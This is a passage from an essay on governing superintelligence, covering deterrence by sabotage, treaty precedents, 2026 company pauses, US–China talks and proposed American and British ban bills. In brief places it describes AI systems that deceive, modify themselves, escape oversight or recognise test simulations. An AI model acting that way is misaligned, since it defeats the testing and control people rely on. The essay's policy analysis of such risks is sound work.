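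### Threatening sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence could disable the project with covert sabotage, a cyberattack or, at worst, bombs. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

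Threats of this kind can make restraint a better choice than racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 90 and mutual restraint 60. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave the racing state with 50. Racing is then worse than restraint only if the sabotage has more than a 75% chance of success, so a rival with a 50% chance would not deter the state from racing.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler because it threatens retaliation for using a weapon, which everyone would notice. Deterring superintelligence means threatening rivals for building it, and nobody knows how close is too close. A state might strike too late or attack a harmless project. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret.

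*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. A state might then have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war.

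Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. A treaty would at least define what is forbidden, and inspectors could confirm a violation before anyone attacked. The draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* allows something like this. It requires members to help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against development in countries that have not joined, but it does not say whether those measures could include bombing a data centre.

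### Cloning, nuclear tests and germ weapons

People who think a ban is hopeless often say that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. Human cloning is the usual counterexample. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. But those who obeyed gave up very little, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and a cloned baby would bring neither profit nor military power. Cloning shows that a technology can be possible and stay unused, but it is weak evidence of how states behave when they badly want a technology.

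States wanted to test nuclear weapons, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

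A later agreement is closer to a limit on training runs. In 1974 the two superpowers set a ceiling of 150 kilotons on underground tests, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed to let each other measure explosions on site. Rivals who distrust each other can therefore keep to a numerical limit if they can measure compliance. But both countries already had large arsenals when they agreed, while a ban on superintelligence would require rivals to stop before either had built one.

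The Soviet germ weapons programme is the main warning that a country can secretly break a ban it has signed. The programme violated a 1972 convention that provided no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. From outside, a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and a data centre used for banned AI work can look much like one used for permitted work.

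AI, like the biology behind germ weapons, has many peaceful uses. But training a frontier model currently takes an enormous building full of traceable chips, so it is hard to hide, like a nuclear test. As algorithms improve, training will need fewer chips and, like developing germ weapons, will be easier to hide. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce now than in ten years.

### The pauses of 2026

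Companies have slowed down this year without a treaty. Besides its 14-day rule, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to alignment and security, and says no incident caused the delay.

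Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI likewise says that its September pause hurt the company. Google has meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October.

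These pauses show that a company will accept some loss to reduce a danger, which the prisoner's dilemma does not predict. But a pause reassures rivals only if they can see it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month to investors in October, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

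Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and says those companies then often take an interest in those practices. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is real, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. A company could set the same example without leading the race.

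The American government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. Auditors could make it easier to believe a company that says it has paused. But the accord does not penalise a company that races, and it does not cover Chinese labs.

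Binding rules also have critics. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects the largest labs to write the rules in their own favour. Both are good reasons to let companies appeal and to make regulators publish their decisions, but a lab trusted to regulate itself has a worse version of the same conflict of interest.

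### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements differ mainly in that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI of any kind.

The channel sets no limits, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close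 to the most that relations now allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the talks had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these methods may be the most useful part of the talks, because two governments that saw the same alarming test results would be more likely to agree about the danger. In a stag hunt, restraint can't begin without that agreement.

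At present they do not appear to agree. Trump said after the September summit that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and perhaps two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, so by Trump's estimate the United States has more room to slow down than by Amodei's. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology almost entirely positive and said he would not allow "globalist" regulation of it (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). These remarks suggest that his government believes the risk is low and the potential gain is large.

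Xi Jinping told Trump the same day that their countries should make sure AI stays under human control. He may mean it, but China is behind and would also gain if the United States slowed down. Trump suspects that this is Xi's motive. China could make its position more convincing by offering to let inspectors into its data centres.

Bessent says the two countries agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement would not limit how capable machines become, and neither country has explained how the other could check that it was being followed.

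The dispute between the United States and China over chips is getting worse. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and signed a pact with nine partners to protect AI supply chains. Export controls force governments to learn who owns chips and who uses them, which a treaty would also require. But they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which no American register would cover. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the Shenzhen meeting as warm but without a major breakthrough.

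### The G20

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the four safeguards he proposed: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public.

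Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The letter says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The four safeguards do not limit how capable machines can become, so a country could accept all of them and still race its rivals.

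They also conflict with the American "Carolina Principles", which every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed in September. The non-binding principles ask governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI, and leaders are due to adopt them at Trump's golf club in Florida in December (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). China's support is another reason to treat Xi's calls for control with some caution, although signing a non-binding text may only show that he wanted a good meeting with Trump that month.

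The timetable is slow as well. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, as in METR's original data, it would grow eightfold between Burnham's speech and the Manchester summit. Burnham acknowledges that the world cannot wait that long to act. His institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the Florida meeting. Those may matter more than the compact, because rivals cannot enforce a limit until they agree on how to measure what their machines can do.

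## Who is entitled to decide, and what have they said?

Only about a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China. If those two governments agreed on how capable machines may become, everyone else would be subject to their decision, and might die if they set the limit too high. Altman says society must decide how much smarter than people AI should be. He doesn't say which society he means or how it could decide for members who disagree.

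### Developers

Developers can claim the right to decide because people in free countries do not usually need permission to write software, and because nobody knows more about a model than the staff who trained it.

But freedom to take risks normally covers only one's own life. A climber may attempt a dangerous cliff without asking the village below, but may not loosen boulders above it. The law usually makes companies pay for harm they cause to bystanders, which gives them a reason to be careful. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, and a company that caused human extinction would pay nothing.

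Experts are better at judging how large a risk is than whether people should take it, just as a surgeon knows the odds of an operation but the patient decides whether to have it. The experts also disagree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed a ban. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". So a lab that goes ahead may not have even its own staff's agreement.

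People outside the lab who don't accept the risk have no say in the decision. They can decline to buy the product, but they will still be exposed to the risk.

### Voters

Majorities often impose risks on minorities. People who voted against a new motorway, for example, can still be killed in a crash on it. Most people accept this because the risk is small, the benefits are widely shared and the losing side can try to reverse the decision at the next election. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no next election, so the usual justification for overruling a minority is much weaker.

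Elections also leave out foreigners. About 96% of the world's people are not American and cannot vote in the country where most frontier labs work. Many political philosophers hold that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That sounds much less absurd for a machine that could kill people in every country than for an American highway bill.

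John Locke argued in the 17th century that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. By similar reasoning, people who refuse the risk of superintelligence might still have agreed to it indirectly, by living in a society and enjoying its benefits. David Hume replied to Locke's argument in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he would drown if he left. Hume's passenger could at least hope to change ships at the next port, but people who reject superintelligence have nowhere else to go.

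### Governments acting together

A treaty could represent many more people than any one election, including those in countries with no AI industry. But governments represent people unevenly. In the United Nations General Assembly, Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many governments have never won a free election, so their signatures are poor evidence of what their citizens want.

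Governments sometimes accept duties to people not yet born. The 1992 climate convention, for example, commits its members to protecting the climate for present and future generations, though their record since then suggests that such promises are hard to keep.

### Everyone at risk

The most demanding rule would let developers proceed only if everyone they endangered agreed. If even one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would be refusing, so nobody could ever build a superintelligence. Supporters of a permanent ban might welcome this result, but if nobody may impose a serious burden on anyone without consent, a ban is forbidden too. A dying person who hopes that superintelligent machines would find a cure, for example, has not agreed to a ban.

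One way to resolve this is to treat the two choices differently. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. A patient may ask for an experimental drug, but may not demand one whose fumes could kill everyone else in the hospital. A ban is also easier to reverse, though reversing it won't help patients who die before then.

These are good reasons to require more agreement for building than for waiting, though not unanimity. Häggström's condition, approval by a solid majority of the world's population, is a reasonable minimum. But even if two thirds of humanity voted yes, about 2.7 billion people would be overruled, counting children, whose parents or guardians would have to choose for them.

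### People not yet born

People who do not exist yet cannot vote, so someone would have to act as their trustee, much as a court appoints a guardian for a baby who inherits a house. The guardian should generally avoid selling the house if the child can decide what to do with it later. Similarly, a trustee for future people would be reluctant to take a gamble that might prevent them from existing or leave them with no choices to make.

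The same trustee should be wary of a ban that nobody could lift. A "permanent" ban in an American or British statute has no expiry date, but a later legislature can repeal it. Building a superintelligence may be harder to undo than forbidding one, which favours waiting unless another disaster is likely to strike first.

Defenders of succession might also want a trustee for future machines. The role would be odd, because those machines will exist only if people decide to build them.

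### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who can act alone also affects the danger, even if they all mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). Suppose several people can each take the same step without the others' permission. All want the best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the step would do more good than harm differ. If the step is in fact harmful, one overoptimistic person is enough to make it happen. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

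If ten labs could each launch a dangerous machine, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one launched it would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 19% with two labs, and over 99% if ten labs faced the same choice with five successive generations of machine.

Real labs do not judge independently, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all ten relied on a single test that had a 10% chance of passing a dangerous machine, the overall chance of a mistaken launch would also be 10%. Shared methods therefore reduce the curse, but they also make it unlikely that any lab will notice when the test is wrong.

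Something similar happened in physics. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish experiments on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because he feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results. German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives that same month. Germany did not build a bomb during the war, so the publication did less harm than Szilard had feared, but one laboratory's decision to publish had undone the restraint of the others.

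Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The group can share its evidence before anyone acts. Each member can also demand stronger evidence than it would if it alone could act. To keep the total risk below 10%, each of the ten labs would have to reduce its own chance of error from 10% to about 1%. Alternatively, everyone can defer to a group decision. If the ten labs launched only when at least six voted in favour, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 1 in 7,000. That figure again assumes independent errors, and ten labs that relied on the same bad test would all vote the wrong way.

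Requiring unanimity has the opposite weakness, because one lab's mistake can block a safe machine. If each of ten labs independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the machine dangerous, the chance that at least one will block it is 65%. Such a delay means deaths the machine could have prevented, but launching a dangerous machine could kill everyone, so the rule should lean towards caution without giving every lab a veto.

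The argument assumes that everybody wants the same thing. But companies also want profits and governments want power, so some might go ahead even if they believed the machine was dangerous for everyone else. This strengthens the case for taking the decision away from individual labs. It does not show which group should decide instead, because a vote among ten labs would leave out the same billions of people as a decision by one lab.

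### What people tell pollsters

De Garis polled the audiences at his talks, but pollsters have since put similar questions to representative samples. Three of these polls' sponsors, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute (an American think tank), want tighter rules on AI. Another sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which commissioned a poll from Gallup, mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals.

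| Sponsor and date | Sample | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63%, with 16% against |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |
| ControlAI, same poll | The same people | Make developers prove their systems safe before release | 87% |
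| Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80%, with 9% preferring speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Do not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64%, with 5% for the status quo of fast, unregulated development |

With samples this large, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than about three points. The wording matters much more. In the British poll, support rose by 27 points when the question changed from outlawing smarter-than-human AI to requiring proof of safety. The second policy could have much the same effect as the first if nobody can prove safety, but it sounds like ordinary product regulation.

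The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build superhuman AI. Suppose 15% of a country would never allow it, 50% would allow it once scientists had proved it safe, and 35% would allow it sooner. A poll would find 65% in favour of a ban until safety is proved, but only 15% in favour of a ban that continued after that. The 64% is therefore good evidence of support for a conditional ban but weak evidence of support for a permanent one.

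In the Gallup poll, about four in five Americans also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. The pollsters did not make people choose between this and slowing down, so the poll supports both a campaigner who says Americans want to slow down and a lab that says they want to win.

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a newer American poll, by Politico, in which about two in three people saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and the question did not measure what either would give up to reduce the risk.

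In November's midterms, voters also passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres. Giella adds that 70% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area. But people may oppose a local data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and still be happy for superintelligence to be built elsewhere. Measures to restrict data centres also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong.

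Attitudes also differ between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of people in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. The question was about existing products, and the Chinese sample included only people with internet access, who are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The results still suggest that a world vote might go very differently from an American one.

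### The American bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy a superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains this term as any system that takes 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced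 AI.

The department would watch for what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban systems that showed these characteristics. Developers of other advanced systems would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before public release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

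Under the bill, executives and others who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the intellectual property and other assets involved. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls to support them.

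The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low for 2026. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. According to Congress Docket's summary, a rival Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, would have set the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ and let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. That threshold is ten times higher and would exempt many models that Sanders and Casar would pause.

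The length of the pause would depend partly on the president, who nominates the heads of federal departments. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving those posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people willing to write lenient rules. A fixed review date, or a vote in Congress on whether to end the pause, would make both harder to do.

### Applying the definition before anyone builds the machine

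The sponsors changed their definition during September. The definition in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easily modified to do so. That wording would also have covered artificial general intelligence. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day and that Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to qualify, in which case the first definition could have outlawed the model on the day of its release.

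By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is still broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a machine would only have to exceed people by a small margin, and in most fields instead of nearly all. It also leaves unclear which people the machine must exceed. Suppose a court tested a model on 100 tasks, and the model beat the average adult at 85 of them and the best expert at 30. If the judge chose the average adult as the standard, the model would be illegal and its makers could face prison, but it would be legal if the judge chose the best expert.

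The bill's second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system meets it. Regulators would have to rely on simulations, which a capable model might recognise.

Both definitions describe a finished machine. A developer cannot know before training whether the result will meet either of them, and prosecuting the developer afterwards would be too late if the machine were as dangerous as the sponsors believe. The rest of the bill would have to provide protection earlier. Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, regulators can read a plan in advance, and testers can look for precursors in a partly trained model or its predecessor.

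British law offers a precedent for setting a limit early. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker recalled the committee on human fertilisation led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. It proposed in 1984 that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long. Parliament made the rule law in 1990, and scientists came close to the limit only in 2016.

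The 14-day rule worked partly because anyone can count days. The pause in the American bill resembles Warnock's rule more than the ban does, because computing operations can also be counted. But an embryo on its 14th day is at about the same stage in every laboratory, whereas 10²⁵ operations can produce more capable systems as algorithms improve. Each time the number was revised, people would have to argue again about how much ability is too much.

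The bill's wording on precursors also needs to be more precise. A chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive people, and many existing agents can edit the software that runs them. If any such ability counted, the bill would ban many current products. Casar presumably does not intend that, since he said the bill would not pause all AI and praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. If an ability counted only at a dangerous level, the department would have to decide how much deception is dangerous.

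### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. The draft would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions scientific consensus and public support as a way to end the prohibition, but the bill's stated purpose mentions neither.

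Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, so it does not have the government's backing. Introduction is only the first stage, before any debate on the bill's principles. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often use them to draw attention to an issue.

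Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome that ministers should treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and that delaying international talks would make losing control more likely. He belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, less than a tenth of the members of the two Houses, who support ControlAI's call for binding rules.

Sobel had already worked with ControlAI on amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Like Miotti's definition, this excludes any machine that people can control, and it might include a less intelligent system that spread through computer networks. The definition makes sense for deciding when to switch off a data centre,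 because the minister would be responding to something already happening. It would be much less useful for deciding which machines to forbid, because inspectors might not discover that a machine could escape until it had escaped.

Citizens can petition for the same result. Woolley's petition, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, asks the British government to pursue a worldwide ban and an agreed safe path for developing advanced AI. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that reach 100,000. A petition can show that many people care, but it does not count the people who disagree.

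### The case against the bills

President Trump argues against a ban on the grounds that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate and that the United States is ahead. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations in September, according to Roll Call. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The second remark is partly a claim about who should decide. Trump won a national election, whereas the officials of an international regulator would not have to face American voters. That is a fair reason for Congress to keep control of any treaty. But his election gives him little authority to take risks on behalf of other countries. About 77 million people voted for him in 2024, roughly 1% of the people a superintelligence could endanger.

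His administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order that created a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler have proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. These measures would be easier to pass than a ban, but a company willing to take large risks could ignore them.

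Some people who take the danger seriously have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach". He has urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an agreement that each side can verify and enforce. Others object to a compulsory pause at home before any such agreement exists. Casar replies that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

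Even some supporters of the bill may not want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. He endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future", and a conditional prohibition would also provide that.

### After the midterms

Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech on 2 December, calling AI a "national emergency". He pointed out that health inspectors would close a restaurant whose food made customers sick, while Congress lets companies develop a product that experts warn could wipe out humanity (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). The comparison is a good argument for regulation, though inspectors usually close a restaurant after finding a problem. The bill would require companies to get approval first,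 which is closer to how governments treat new medicines.

He also answered the charge of alarmism, saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a strong reason to pause while the danger is unclear, but a weaker one for keeping a ban after researchers have shown that a machine is safe.

Sanders used expert opinion to show how great the danger is and public opinion to claim the authority to act. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, and a poll in which 81% of Americans said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. The poll supports his demand for action better than it supports his particular bill, because people who want Congress to do more may want anything from protections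 for children to a ban on superintelligence.

The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next. Trump's term runs until January 2029. If he vetoed the bill, Sanders and Casar would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.
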